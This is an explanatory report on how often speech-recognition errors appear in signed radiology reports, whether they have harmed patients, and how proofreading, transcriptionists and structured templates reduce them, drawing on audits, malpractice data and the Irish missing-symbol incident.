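Results conflict on whether reports on procedures, such as biopsies, contain more errors than other reports. At Mayo, the odds of an error were 1.91 times as high in reports on procedures as in diagnostic reports. In Toronto, among reports made with speech recognition, those on procedures had the lowest rate of major errors, at 13%. The odds of an error at Mayo were also 1.55 times as high when radiologists reinterpreted scans from other hospitals.

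### Differences between radiologists

Nearly every radiologist signs some reports that contain errors. Dolin reviewed only five to ten reports from each of his 41 colleagues and found at least one error from 40 of them. Significant errors were concentrated among fewer radiologists. AuntMinnie's figures imply that 22 radiologists made at least one and only five made more than one, in which case those five made 23 of the 40 significant errors.

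Ringler and colleagues also found that error rates varied significantly between radiologists, and Chang and colleagues found considerable variation in Melbourne. These findings don't explain why the rates differ. A radiologist with a high rate might speak indistinctly, edit carelessly or report more CT scans than the others. If a few people produce most of the serious errors, a department's average is a poor guide to the risk in a particular radiologist's reports.

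Experience makes no consistent difference. At Aberdeen, trainees in their first three years had errors in 2.7% of their reports, more senior trainees in 5.2% and fully qualified radiologists in 3.6%, counting both speech-recognition and typed reports. Neither the Tygerberg nor the Toronto researchers found a significant effect of seniority.

A second reader does not guarantee an error-free report either. In Michigan, reports signed by both a trainee and a senior radiologist had fewer significant errors (18%) than those signed by a senior radiologist alone (24%). In Cork, 60% of the errors were in reports that a trainee and a senior radiologist had both read. Twomey suspected that the senior radiologists had changed the text without proofreading their changes. That may be right, but the 60% doesn't show that double-read reports were worse. If 60% of all the reports had two readers, we would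 expect them to contain 60% of the errors even if they were no worse than the rest.

Radiologists in Cork signed two-thirds of the faulty reports between 4 and 6 p.m., which Twomey attributed to fatigue and the rush to finish the day's work. But they may also sign a large share of all their reports at that time, and without knowing that share, nobody can say how much riskier the late afternoon is.

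Quiet surroundings seem to reduce errors more than a better microphone does. Radiologists in Aberdeen made fewer errors in quiet areas, and the benefit was greatest with speech recognition. A microphone upgrade at the Mayo Clinic made no significant difference to error rates.

### Speakers of English as a second language

Researchers disagree on whether people who dictate in a second language sign more faulty reports.

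| Reports | English as first language | English as second language |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, speech recognition | 4.2% with errors | 5.9% with errors |
| Aberdeen, typed | 2.2% with errors | 1.8% with errors |
| Tygerberg, speech recognition | 19.5% with errors | 27.6% with errors |
| Michigan, speech recognition | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Toronto, speech recognition | No significant difference | No significant difference |

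In the Aberdeen figures, second-language speakers had more errors than their colleagues only when they used speech recognition. They had slightly fewer when a person typed their reports, so they were probably not careless editors, and the software seems to have caused the extra errors.

The two percentages and the overall rate of 25.6% imply that first-language speakers dictated only about 70 of the 300 Tygerberg reports, so the gap of eight percentage points could well be due to chance.

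Scaranelo had expected a difference in Toronto. She thought there was none because the software had been trained on several hours of each radiologist's dictation. Such training might explain why the hospitals' results differ, but Tygerberg's radiologists also had customised voice profiles.

First language may also be the wrong thing to measure. The software used in Cork had difficulty with Irish accents, and the radiologists got better results by pronouncing troublesome words the American way. A native speaker whose accent is rare in the training data could have more trouble than a second-language speaker whose accent is common there. The audits grouped people by first language and did not measure how accurately the software transcribed each person's speech.

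### Radiologists' estimates of their own error rates

While Quint was analysing the Michigan reports, her team asked all 106 senior radiologists in the department what percentage of its signed reports contained errors that could confuse a reader. Of the 88 who replied, 35 estimated 5% or less, 20 estimated 5% to 10%, and 20 estimated 10% to 20%. Only eight chose 20% to 30%, the range that contained the audit's result.

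They were even more confident about their own reports, with 56% estimating their error rate at below 5% and another 23% at below 10%. One colleague later checked 100 of his or her own reports, chosen at random, and found significant errors in 25%.

The comparison exaggerates how wrong the survey respondents were, because they were estimating the error rate for all of the department's reports, while the audit covered only long CT reports on complicated patients. If the department also produced many short X-ray reports, its overall rate was probably below 23%, and some of those who estimated 10% to 20% may have been right. Quint's team acknowledged that the result might have been different for shorter reports. The many estimates of 5% or less still look too low, since Quint told AuntMinnie that radiologists at other centres had contacted her about similarly high rates in their own departments.

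Twomey's colleagues in Cork were also surprised by her results, and several asked for their own error rates. She said the department's rate had fallen from 14% for 2008 reports to 3% for 2011 reports. But the same article says the error rate was constant throughout the period, which may refer only to the serious errors.

At the Mayo Clinic, where the monthly audit was part of a quality programme, the error rate fell by 4.3% over 40 months. Ringler and colleagues do not say whether that means 4.3 percentage points, which would be a large improvement, or 4.3% of the original rate, which would be a very small one.

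### Counts from 2020 onwards

Most of these audits are more than a decade old. Newer figures come mainly from researchers testing proofreading software, who needed to know how many errors real reports contained.

In *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Chaudhari, Liu and Chen (2022) used signed reports from the University of California, San Francisco, dictated in August 2020 with Nuance's PowerScribe. A medical trainee read sentences chosen at random from the impression sections. Of 1,762 usable sentences, 34 (1.9%) contained an error. Nineteen of these were missing a word, and only two had an extra word.

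Impressions in that collection averaged about 3.5 sentences, so up to 7% of them would contain an error. The findings section is usually longer, and in Michigan it contained 63 significant errors, compared with 18 in the impression. If the San Francisco errors were split between the sections in the same proportion, whole reports would average about 0.3 errors, and up to 30% would contain at least one. This is a rough upper estimate, because the Michigan reports were all CT and the San Francisco ones included many X-rays. Even so, it does not suggest that reports from 2020 had far fewer errors than those from 2010.

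The highest recent figure comes second-hand from Deepgram, a company that sells speech recognition, which cites a 2024 study in the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 3,233 CT and MRI reports in the study, 44.2% contained speech-recognition errors and 3.2% contained clinically significant ones. Error rates were higher for longer reports, reports dictated by trainees and reports dictated on overnight shifts. Deepgram does not say when the radiologists dictated the reports or whether all of them had been signed. The 44.2% is above Melbourne's 36% for scans other than X-rays, and the 3.2% is close to Cork's 3%.

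Two much larger studies found lower error rates, but they are not specific to speech recognition. For *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports written at a hospital in Kunming, China, between March and May 2025. They found errors in 4.6% of the reports, each of which a junior doctor had drafted and a senior doctor had reviewed. The errors include contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, which a radiologist can introduce even without speech recognition.

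*RadCLARE* (2025) gives a similar figure of 4.19% for errors of meaning in 571,264 finalised reports from before a hospital introduced checking software. The rate was 7.57% for MRI, 4.29% for CT and 1.72% for X-rays, the same ranking as in the older audits. Among 873,030 reports written with the software in use, the overall rate was 0.85%.

Emergency reports, which the Kunming researchers excluded, may contain more errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a team led by Shen (2026) ran a model on 800 Chinese emergency reports that radiologists had already verified. The model flagged 117 genuine errors, or nearly 15 per 100 reports, about three times the rate in Kunming. The model may have missed others.

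Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the lowest error rates, in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*. They confirmed errors in 14 of 1,000 reports (1.4%) from a public American database and in 0.7% of reports from each of two chest X-ray collections. These are minimum rates, because doctors checked only the reports that the software had flagged. Although the study is recent, the reports are older, so the low rates are not evidence that errors have become rarer.

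Nobody has a reliable figure for how many signed reports contain speech-recognition errors today. The best available estimate is that about 3% of CT and MRI reports contain clinically significant errors, but it comes from one study that Deepgram describes only in outline. Recent figures for errors of any kind range from about 1% to 44%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The newest recognisers, such as MedASR, make far fewer mistakes than older ones in some tests. They may already be reducing errors in signed reports, but no audit has shown this, and none of the figures above covers only reports dictated with them.

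## Whether the errors have harmed patients

A review of malpractice claims found nine in which speech-recognition errors contributed to a patient's injury, but clear cases involving radiology reports are hard to find. In the best-documented cases of harm from wrong text, a transcriptionist had typed the words. The largest review of faulty radiology reports examined more than 24,000 in Ireland and found no injuries, but most of those reports had a milder fault than the typical dictation error.

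### From a wrong word to an injury

Five things normally have to happen before a wrong word injures a patient. The error survives signing, a doctor reads the report, the doctor believes the wrong text, the doctor acts on it, and the patient ends up worse off than with a correct report. The expected number of injured patients is therefore a product:

Patients harmed = N × s × r × b × a × h

N is the number of reports, and s is the share signed with an error that could matter. Of those, r is the share that doctors read, b is the share of read reports that they believe, a is the share of believed reports that they act on, and h is the share of those actions that do harm.

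Most audits find potentially harmful errors in 2% to 10% of signed reports. At 2%, a department issuing 100,000 reports a year would sign 2,000 with such an error. If half of the remaining errors passed each of the four later steps that lead to harm, 125 patients a year would be harmed. If a tenth passed each step, one patient would be harmed every five years. Both fractions are hypothetical, but the audits are compatible with either result because auditors judged what an error might do and did not follow the patients.

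The evidence on the later steps is mostly anecdotal. For example, doctors do not read every report. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Peter Harris*, a coroner describes a CT report that mentioned lung nodules and raised the possibility of a spreading cancer. No clinician saw the report, including the surgeon who had requested the scan. The report's wording was not at fault, and one case is not enough to estimate how often reports go unread.

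Whether doctors believe wrong text depends on what else they know. The doctor in Doncaster who received a measurement of "20 cm" rejected it at once, and cancer specialists in Cork queried reports that looked wrong to them. According to Patient Safety Solutions, nearly a quarter of speech-recognition reports on breast imaging in Toronto had a major error, but the researchers did not think any patient had suffered, because teams discussed most cases before treatment. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* warns that a referrer's understanding of a report can differ considerably from the radiologist's, even without a transcription error.

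Some harm could bypass these steps. A doctor may act on a draft before the radiologist has corrected it. Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (2018) raises this danger about records marked "dictated but not read". Even a nonsense error that nobody believes can do harm if treatment has to wait while the doctor finds out what the radiologist meant. *Write First Time* says such confusion could delay treatment or lead to unnecessary procedures, including extra scans, but gives no cases.

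### Malpractice claims

The most direct count of injuries comes from Topaz, Schaffer and colleagues (2018), in *Medical Malpractice Trends*. Among about 51,000 closed malpractice claims, they found nine (about one in 5,700) in which speech-recognition errors had led to harm, according to Relias Media's *Speech Recognition Technology for EDs May Increase Malpractice Risks*. Li Zhou, who worked on the study, said the technology had contributed to these cases but had not directly caused the harm.

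The number of cases rose over time, but doctors were also using speech recognition more, so the rise does not show that each dictated document had become riskier. Other claims involved sloppy record-keeping, and lead researcher Max Topaz said the team could not be certain how far speech-recognition errors were related to it.

Relias Media does not describe the nine cases or say how many involved radiology. In *The role of radiology in diagnostic error*, Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo (2017) studied a claims database run by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals. CRICO's foundation also funded the study by Topaz and colleagues. Radiology was mainly responsible for 1,325 of 29,777 cases, or 4.4%. If it had the same share of the nine, we would expect less than one radiology case.

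Radiologists dictate much more than most doctors, though, and their share of claims may be higher when computer systems are involved. Radiology Business' *EHR a key contributing factor to diagnostic errors in radiology* describes 122 claims in which electronic health records may have contributed to a diagnostic error. Radiology accounted for 25 of them (20.5%). The same share of nine would be about two.

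Relias Media describes one case from an emergency department. A doctor dictated that a 25-year-old woman with an infected arm had missed her "period", and the software typed a punctuation mark instead of the word. She returned the next day with a worse infection, and a doctor prescribed an antibiotic that pregnant women should not take. The error had therefore gone uncorrected at signing and may have influenced treatment, but the article doesn't report whether she was pregnant or whether the drug caused any harm.

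Lawsuits against radiologists are mostly about misread images. *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims*, from Becker's ASC, summarises an analysis of 1,165 American suits from 2008 to 2018. Missed, delayed or incorrect readings accounted for 82.9%, errors in procedures for 9.5%, communication errors for 5.9%, and mixed or other causes for the rest. Wrong words in reports can explain only some of the roughly 69 suits over communication errors, because that category would also cover correct results that nobody received.

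Siegal and colleagues give a much higher figure for communication failures, 23% of their 1,325 radiology cases, at least partly because their coders could record several contributing factors for each case. The failure was in telling the doctor who ordered the scan in 13% of cases and in telling the patient in 10%. Neither of their two detailed examples involves a wrong word. In one, a second reading of a neck X-ray found that the patient's airway might become blocked. The radiologist recorded this but nobody telephoned the result, and the patient died. In the other, a radiologist found a small lung nodule but did not tick the "abnormal result" box, so the family doctor never learned of it, and three years later the patient had lung cancer.

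Both analyses could also have counted text errors as misreadings. Suppose a radiologist says "new mass" and the recogniser writes "no mass". A lawyer who later compares the signed report with the scan will see a mass that the report says isn't there. Without the recording, the obvious explanation is that the radiologist missed the mass, and the suit will count as a diagnostic error.

### The $140 million insulin verdict

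The Joint Commission's main example of harm, the insulin overdose, probably did not involve speech recognition.

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old diabetic in Alabama, died in 2008. Her doctor had dictated prescription information by telephone, and someone in India copied it incorrectly, according to Associated Press' *Ala. hospital must pay $140M in ex-patient’s death* (2012). *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) reports that the hospital's American transcription company had passed the work to two Indian firms. Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards* says a transcriptionist "misheard" the instructions. None of these accounts mentions speech recognition.

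The Joint Commission has changed its description of the case. The original version, *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015), warned about both traditional transcription and speech recognition, and said the hospital had sent the summary abroad "for transcription". By 2022 the description warned only about speech recognition and said the hospital had sent the summary abroad "for editing", so it now presents the case as an example of an editor correcting a recogniser's draft. Both versions call the case "related to" speech recognition, but neither explains how.

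*Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, a review for doctors, uses the same death to illustrate errors in which "transcription or dictation systems" misinterpret speech. It also mentions a patient who received 150 mg of the epilepsy drug Keppra instead of 1,500 mg, had a seizure and suffered permanent neurological damage. A court awarded $11.2 million. The review attributes the wrong dose to "a similar error", so it is unclear whether a person or a program misinterpreted the dictation.

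The trial accounts describe the Indian workers transcribing a doctor's dictation, though they could have been correcting a recogniser's draft. On that evidence, the verdict shows the danger of poorly supervised transcriptionists but doesn't show how often recognisers injure patients.

The case is more useful for showing how a wrong dose went unnoticed. The nurse preparing the transfer could not get the original medication form because the hospital's records department was scanning it. The nurse took the dose from the typed summary, which the doctor had neither checked nor signed, and wrote it on an order form that carried the doctor's signature. The order looked valid to staff at the rehabilitation hospital, and nobody there questioned a dose ten times too high. A wrong measurement in a radiology report could cause similar harm if a doctor copied it from an unsigned draft into a referral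 letter, where it would look like the doctor's own statement.

The size of the award is weak evidence of how dangerous transcription errors are. The family's lawyer had suggested $70 million and attributed the jury's decision to outrage. Jurors had heard that the hospital saved two cents a line by outsourcing, and that the Indian firms worked to lower accuracy standards than American firms. The hospital and most of the other defendants later settled for undisclosed sums.

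### Ireland's missing "less than" symbol

Ireland's public health service, the HSE, keeps scans and reports from hospitals across the country in one national system. On 24 July 2017 a radiologist reported that the "less than" symbol was disappearing between the system's dictation component and other programs. A report of "< 50% stenosis" (narrowing by less than half) in the carotid artery, in the neck, would appear in those programs as "50% stenosis". A surgeon might then recommend an unnecessary operation.

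The fault had existed since the system opened in 2011. It affected 24,275 reports at 33 sites, or 0.24% of all reports in the system. Within four days of its discovery, engineers had installed a temporary fix that replaced the symbol with the words "less than". The HSE then had hospitals review every affected report, and described the results in *NIMIS ‘&lt;’ Symbol Incident* (2018).

Radiologists, or the other specialists who had written the reports, reviewed most of them in a program that showed the correct and faulty versions side by side. They marked each difference as insignificant or referred it to the doctor in charge of the patient, who checked whether it had led to wrong treatment. Departments could also clear reports by letter if they were satisfied that the missing symbol would not affect diagnosis, treatment or follow-up.

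In a smaller group of reports, the author had left no space between the symbol and the next letter, and the rest of the sentence disappeared too, probably because the software treated the symbol as the start of formatting code. Reviewers checked these reports on paper.

| What was missing | Reports | How reviewers checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol only | 24,002 | 15,929 side by side, 8,073 by letter | 63 referred; no harm or wrong treatment |
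| The symbol and the rest of the sentence | 273 | On paper | One missed follow-up scan; no harm |

The patient who missed a scan should have had one after 12 months. The hospital recalled the patient, and the new scan showed nothing of concern.

Reviewers judged that 63 of the 24,002 texts, or 0.26%, might have misled a doctor in a way that affected care. Their standards may have varied between hospitals. University Hospital Waterford referred 36 of its 501 reports to treating doctors, while all the other hospitals together referred 27 of 23,774. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin had the most affected reports, 4,048, and referred none. Waterford's rate was more than 60 times that of the other hospitals, which suggests that its reviewers were more cautious, though its reports may also have been riskier. If every hospital had referred reports at Waterford's rate, treating doctors would have checked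 about 1,700 cases instead of 63.

Finding no harm in 24,275 reports does not prove that the risk was zero. If each faulty report had a probability p of harming a patient, the chance of finding no harm in n reports would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three puts the upper 95% bound on the risk of harm from each faulty report at 3 / 24,275, or about 1 in 8,000.

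The bound assumes that the review would have found every injury. Treating doctors checked what had happened to the patient only when a reviewer referred the report, so an injury could have gone unnoticed if the reviewer marked the report "insignificant". Departments also cleared a third of the reports by letter. Counting only the reports that reviewers compared side by side or on paper raises the bound to about 1 in 5,400.

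Many doctors also saw the correct text, which remained in the program where hospitals store their radiology reports and in copies printed from it. Only one site sent faulty text electronically to family doctors, who depend most on the wording. Another 3,823 of the affected reports, mostly from departments other than radiology, also displayed correctly in the main image viewer and lost the symbol only in other programs.

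An interface problem, not misrecognition, caused the missing symbols, and their effects were usually mild. "50%" and "less than 50%" may lead to the same treatment, but "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" should not. In the signed notes Zhou studied, physicians judged 6.4% of the errors clinically significant, about 25 times the share of missing symbols that the Irish reviewers referred. An upper limit on risk calculated from the missing symbols therefore does not apply to dictation errors.

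The 273 reports with missing text more closely resemble omissions by a recogniser, because the words were missing in every program. None led to harm, but with so few reports the rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk as high as 1 in 91. If a department signed 10,000 reports a year containing errors, that risk would mean about 110 injured patients a year, compared with about one at the other bound of 1 in 8,000. The true number is probably far below 110, but the Irish figures can't establish that.

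The HSE credits the good outcome to doctors' judgement and to the other information they had about their patients. That is plausible for surgery on a neck artery, since a surgeon would normally want more than one sentence in a report before making such a serious decision. It is less convincing for a follow-up scan, because a doctor has nothing to question when the recommendation is missing from the report. The one known error in treatment involved a missing recommendation.

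### Individual cases in radiology

A lawsuit over a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer shows how wrong text can pass every check, although people, rather than speech-recognition software, had typed the reports. In 2009 an American radiology practice scanned a man with a nodule in his right lung. The CT report sent to his family doctor contained findings from a woman's normal chest X-ray, and the doctor phoned the man to say his scan was clear. A year later he still had a cough, and a radiologist who looked up the old images saw a mass that had since grown significantly. The man had terminal cancer. NORCAL Group's *EHR Integration Problems Contribute to Delayed Diagnosis of Lung Cancer* (2017) describes how each person who handled the report missed the mistake.

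The text contained several clues to the error. It described an X-ray in a report on a CT scan and discussed the left lung of a woman, but the transcriptionist typed it anyway. A second radiologist, signing for a colleague who was away, concentrated on the impression and did not look at the images. The family doctor also read the impression and skimmed the rest. If a speech recogniser turned a dictated abnormality into a normal finding, the text would contain fewer clues.

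Neither side could prove how the reports had become mixed up. The radiologist blamed the transcriptionist for opening the wrong recording, and the transcription company said the radiologist had dictated the woman's results into the man's file. The software had automatically deleted the recordings after two weeks. If a speech recogniser had caused the error, that would have been just as hard to prove a year later.

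*Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* warns that confusing left and right in a report can lead to an amputation on the wrong side or the removal of a patient's only working kidney. But it treats such confusion as a mistake in the radiologist's interpretation and does not link it to speech recognition.

Recent coroners' cases involve failures other than speech-recognition errors. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Anne Dyson* (2025), the coroner worried that information about a patient's symptoms could lead the person interpreting a scan to examine only part of it. Radiology Business' *Coroner calls for action after radiology staff scans the wrong patient* describes how a hospital in Scarborough scanned another woman named Pamela under Pamela Honeybone's name. The mistake delayed the discovery of a mass in Honeybone's abdomen, though the coroner thought it highly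 unlikely to have contributed to her death.

One error in the Cork audit came closer to being dangerous. A report described "significant lymphadenopathy" in a patient who had none. Enlarged lymph nodes in a cancer patient can mean that the disease has spread, so a doctor who believed the report might have ordered more tests or changed the treatment. The published account includes the incorrect sentence and what the radiologist meant, but not what happened to the patient.

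### Patients who read the wrong text

A report can distress a patient without affecting treatment. Diagnostic Imaging's *Why Radiologists Should Review Reports Carefully* (2011) describes a woman it calls Mrs. Anderson, who read her ultrasound report online. The report described a normal gallbladder, but a surgeon had removed hers ten years earlier. It also described several liver abnormalities that ultrasound could not distinguish from spreading cancer. Frantic, she called her clinic to ask which of her reports were correct.

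An MRI showed that the abnormalities were harmless. The gallbladder sentence came from a template of normal findings that the radiologist forgot to edit, not from a speech-recognition error. A misrecognised word could cause the same fear, but one that falsely reassured a patient could be more dangerous, because a patient who reads that a scan shows no cancer may see no reason to attend the next appointment.

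Mrs. Anderson also caught an error that two radiologists had missed. The first had signed the report. The second, who interpreted the MRI scan and later wrote the article, had read only the part of the ultrasound report about the liver. Patients know which organs surgeons have removed and usually which side hurts, so they can sometimes spot a plausible error that a radiologist would miss. They are much less able to recognise a wrong diagnosis or a missing "no".

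Some patients see a report before their doctor does and ask an AI model to explain it. Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, told Imaging Technology News that he had done this with his own scan. The model might flag a speech-recognition error that contradicts the rest of the report. But if the error reads normally, the model will probably give the patient a plain-language explanation of a disease that the radiologist never described.

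The Joint Commission's 2015 examples of transcription errors include one in which a doctor said that a 92-year-old woman had gone to intensive care because of heart disease and "age", which was transcribed as "AIDS". The error could alarm a relative reading the record, who might be less likely than a treating doctor to suspect a mistake.

### How many injuries may go unrecorded

Malpractice claims are a coarse measure of harm. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an average radiologist faces at least one claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. If 2% of that radiologist's reports contained a clinically significant error, there would be 2,000 such reports for each claim. Most claims are also about misread images, so dozens of small injuries from wrong words could occur without changing the number of claims.

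Settlements can keep other cases from becoming public. In the analysis of American radiology suits, 44.5% were settled out of court, and the terms can be confidential, as they were in the insulin case. Healthcare Dive reports a similar difficulty with AI scribes, programs that listen to consultations and write the doctor's notes. No malpractice case involving them is public, but Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the site that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

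Wrong text can go unnoticed for years. In the Irish incident, the symbol disappeared from reports for six years across a national system with about 38,000 users, and the HSE learned of the problem only when one radiologist raised it. Speech-recognition errors are harder to trace because each one is different. Engineers could search the whole archive for a missing symbol, but without the recordings nobody can find every "no" that a radiologist said and the software left out.

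Under-reporting may explain why few minor injuries and unrecognised errors appear in the claims, but it is a weaker explanation for deaths and lasting disabilities, which give families a reason to sue and lawyers a reason to look for the cause. The insulin case took its lawyer four years and a trip to New Delhi. If wrong words in radiology reports often led to death or lasting disability, the 51,000 claims from all of medicine would probably include more than nine cases.

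The Irish review is also stronger evidence than the individual cases, because hospitals checked every faulty report for harm to the patient. Lawsuits start with an injured patient, so they leave out the faulty reports that did no harm. The lung cancer case shows that several people can overlook a glaring error in the same report, but not how often this happens.

Severe injuries from speech-recognition errors in radiology appear to be rare, though few of the people who could have found them were looking for them. The evidence is much weaker on less serious harms, such as extra scans, short delays and frightened patients. A patient who has an unnecessary CT scan because of a wrong word will usually get a normal result, so nobody will have a reason to check the first report.

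## Whether people and report templates catch the errors

Radiologists correct most of the recogniser's mistakes before signing, but the rest are hard for them to find. A transcriptionist who checks the draft usually finds more of the mistakes, but this takes extra time and money. Templates seem to reduce errors in the findings section much more than in the impression. Feedback from colleagues probably helps too, although the studies of it had no comparison groups. Much of the common advice on dictation is sensible but untested.

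### Why radiologists miss their own errors

Pezzullo's *Voice Recognition Dictation* found errors in 90% of reports before signing and 35% after, which implies that radiologists fully corrected about three in five of the faulty drafts. In a study covered by Radiology Business, of software that fills in parts of the report automatically, reports averaged 0.86 errors and radiologists left 0.26 uncorrected, so they caught about 70% of the errors. MedASR would make about nine errors in a 200-word report, and nearly three of them would remain if radiologists caught errors at that rate.

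Haste is usually the main reason people miss these errors, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, but expectation also plays a part. When its writers show audiences medical orders with obvious omissions, people fill the gaps without noticing ("of course they meant milligrams"). Radiologists can miss errors in the same way because they remember what they dictated. Maria Twomey told AuntMinnieEurope that radiologists in Cork now look specifically for omissions and double-check measurements.

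Self-editing also divides the radiologist's attention. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why I Prefer Transcription to Voice Recognition Software*, a radiologist points out that people can dictate while looking at a scan, but to edit they must constantly switch between the scan and the text. This argument is based on experience and includes no estimate of how many errors the switching causes.

If radiologists miss errors because the dictation is fresh in their memory, waiting before rereading should help. Quint's team in Michigan suggested a gap of 6 to 24 hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions. *Write First Time* says research supports a delay but doesn't name a study, and the Royal College of Radiologists lists deferred review among its suggestions. None of them describes a trial comparing immediate rereading with rereading the next day.

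Delayed proofreading would probably catch nonsense errors better than plausible ones. After a day, the radiologist no longer remembers the exact dictation and can see that a phrase is odd. But a radiologist who has forgotten the case has no reason to question "pneumothorax" in place of "no pneumothorax" without reopening the scan. A six-hour wait would also cancel much of the gain in turnaround that led hospitals to buy the software. *Write First Time* describes a delay as often impractical and suggests it mainly for complex reports.

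### What a second reader adds

The comparison by Momenin and colleagues at Wayne State University is the most direct test of how a transcriptionist affects errors in radiology reports. The error rate rose 2.5-fold under self-editing and later rose by another half, to nearly four times the starting rate.

The study provides much weaker evidence about serious errors. The three major errors mentioned in it were all in self-edited reports. Even if the 200 reports that transcriptionists typed or corrected had none, the difference could reasonably be due to chance. Three errors distributed at random between two equal groups would all fall in the self-edited group about one time in eight.

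John Floyd's practice in Iowa found no advantage in having typists transcribe reports. According to Health Imaging, 9% of 498 speech-recognition reports contained an error, compared with 13% when typists transcribed the same reports. One of the practice's hospitals checked another 514 reports and found errors in 9.7% with either method. These typists worked from scratch, whereas the Wayne State transcriptionists corrected a draft. Typing a whole report can introduce new mistakes, which may be why the Wayne State reports were slightly better with corrected drafts than with ordinary typing.

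A transcriptionist who has the recording can restore a dropped "no", but can't tell that the radiologist said "left" while looking at a tumour on the right. Only someone who has seen the scan can catch that, such as the staff radiologists in Basel who check trainees' reports. These staff made a change to "left" about once in 14 reports, and to "right" about as often. Published rates of side errors in signed reports are around 1 in 2,000, and Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude from the difference that staff review regularly stops such errors. It probably does, but the comparison exaggerates the effect, because staff also add "left" or "right" when they describe something the trainee missed, and the published rates leave out errors that nobody noticed.

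Pezzullo's team found that, in a private practice, having radiologists edit their own speech-recognition reports cost more than transcription once the radiologists' time was counted. Dictating with speech recognition took 50% longer, even though the reports were 24% shorter. At average salaries for radiologists and transcriptionists, the extra time cost $6.10 per case, or $76,250 a year, which implies about 12,500 cases a year.

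The delay need not be long either. In an early comparison that AuntMinnie describes, reports waited an average of 35.7 hours from transcription to approval with a typing service and 26 hours with speech recognition. That difference of under ten hours is much shorter than the two days that radiologists in Doncaster feared. The typists made 33 errors in 15,194 words. AuntMinnieEurope also objects that proofreading would catch few drastic mistakes. If 2% of reports contain a clinically significant error, a transcriptionist who never missed one would have to read 50 reports, on average, to find each.

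Departments can limit the expense by sending only some reports for checking. Dennis Williams and colleagues studied this in a 2013 paper also called *Voice Recognition Dictation*. A private group serving six American hospitals let its radiologists send any report to an editor and gave them no financial reason not to. Over three years, 46% of the radiologists used editors, who handled 21% of all reports. These radiologists dictated about 41% more reports than colleagues who edited their own. Using editors may have saved them time, or the busiest radiologists may have been the most eager to use editors. The paper's published summary gives no error rates.

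Departments can still let radiologists choose which reports to send to an editor. Microsoft's *Best practices for Editors*, a help page for its reporting software, explains how editors manage a queue of reports and set up a foot pedal. However, radiologists tend to underestimate their own errors, so a department could instead send all CT and MRI reports, which contain the most errors, or all reports by radiologists who do badly in audits.

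### Templates and structured reports

A structured report puts the text under fixed headings, often with normal findings already filled in ("prepopulated"). The radiologist changes only what is abnormal. If the template already contains "no pleural effusion", the radiologist doesn't need to dictate it, so the recogniser can't drop the "no".

The largest body of evidence is the Basel comparison of trainees' reports with the signed versions from September 2017 to December 2018. Vosshenrich and colleagues ignored words such as "the" and grouped the grammatical forms of each remaining word, because German has several forms of words such as "right". Signed reports averaged 131 words, and staff changed an average of 4.1 of them.

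The department's body imaging and cardiothoracic imaging sections used templates for every examination, while the other sections wrote the findings as prose. Staff changed 0.2 words per report in the findings of the structured reports and 2.0 in the prose ones. These figures compare different sections during the same period, so they do not show that errors fell when a section adopted templates.

Some sections also edit more heavily than others. Neuroradiologists made three-quarters of all the changes to prose findings, though they handled little more than a third of those reports. The published counts give the following rates when neuroradiology is separate:

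| Per 100 reports | Structured sections | Neuroradiology (prose) | Other prose sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed in the findings | 19 | 411 | 78 |
| Words changed in the impression | 249 | 513 | 164 |
| "One", "none", "left" or "right" added to the findings | 1 | 13 | 2 to 3 |
| "One", "none", "left" or "right" added to the impression | 12 | 29 | 8 |

Excluding neuroradiology shrinks the gap in the findings from tenfold to fourfold but makes it more convincing. Every section dictated its impression as prose, so changes to the impression indicate how strictly staff edited. The structured sections made more changes to the impression than the other prose sections did, but far fewer to the findings, so lenient editing can't easily explain the gap.

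Counts of added words suggest that templates reduce the two most common errors, confusion of left with right and of "one" with "none", in the text they supply. Staff added one of these four words to structured findings only once per 100 reports, compared with 6.6 times in all the prose sections together. Vosshenrich and colleagues conclude that structured reporting does not affect these errors. The four words did make up about 8% of the words added to the findings with or without templates, but structured findings needed few changes of any kind. The counts leave out changes other than added words, and some additions were new information instead of corrections.

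Report templates do little to protect the impression from errors. The researchers say this section has to be prose so that it can be tailored to the patient. Across the whole department, 77% of the additions of those four words were in the impression. The family doctor in the lung cancer case also relied on this section.

### Text that templates leave behind

Templates introduce their own errors when the radiologist forgets to change the standard text. The report may then describe a normal liver in the findings and a liver tumour in the impression. The description of Mrs. Anderson's gallbladder as "normal" was an error of this kind.

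An initial study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital found that prepopulated reports alone changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time, according to the systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology*. The radiology department then spent 18 months writing structured reports that contained only the statements needed for diagnosis, and used them for more than 95% of examinations.

*Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014) compared 644 of the new reports with 311 from the initial study. Two radiologists checked each report against its recording, and the recogniser was the same version throughout.

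| Share of reports with at least one | Earlier templates | New structured reports |
|---|---|---|
| Error other than grammar | 33% | 26% |
| Omission that changed the meaning | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Leftover standard text that contradicted the dictation | 3.9% | 0.8% |

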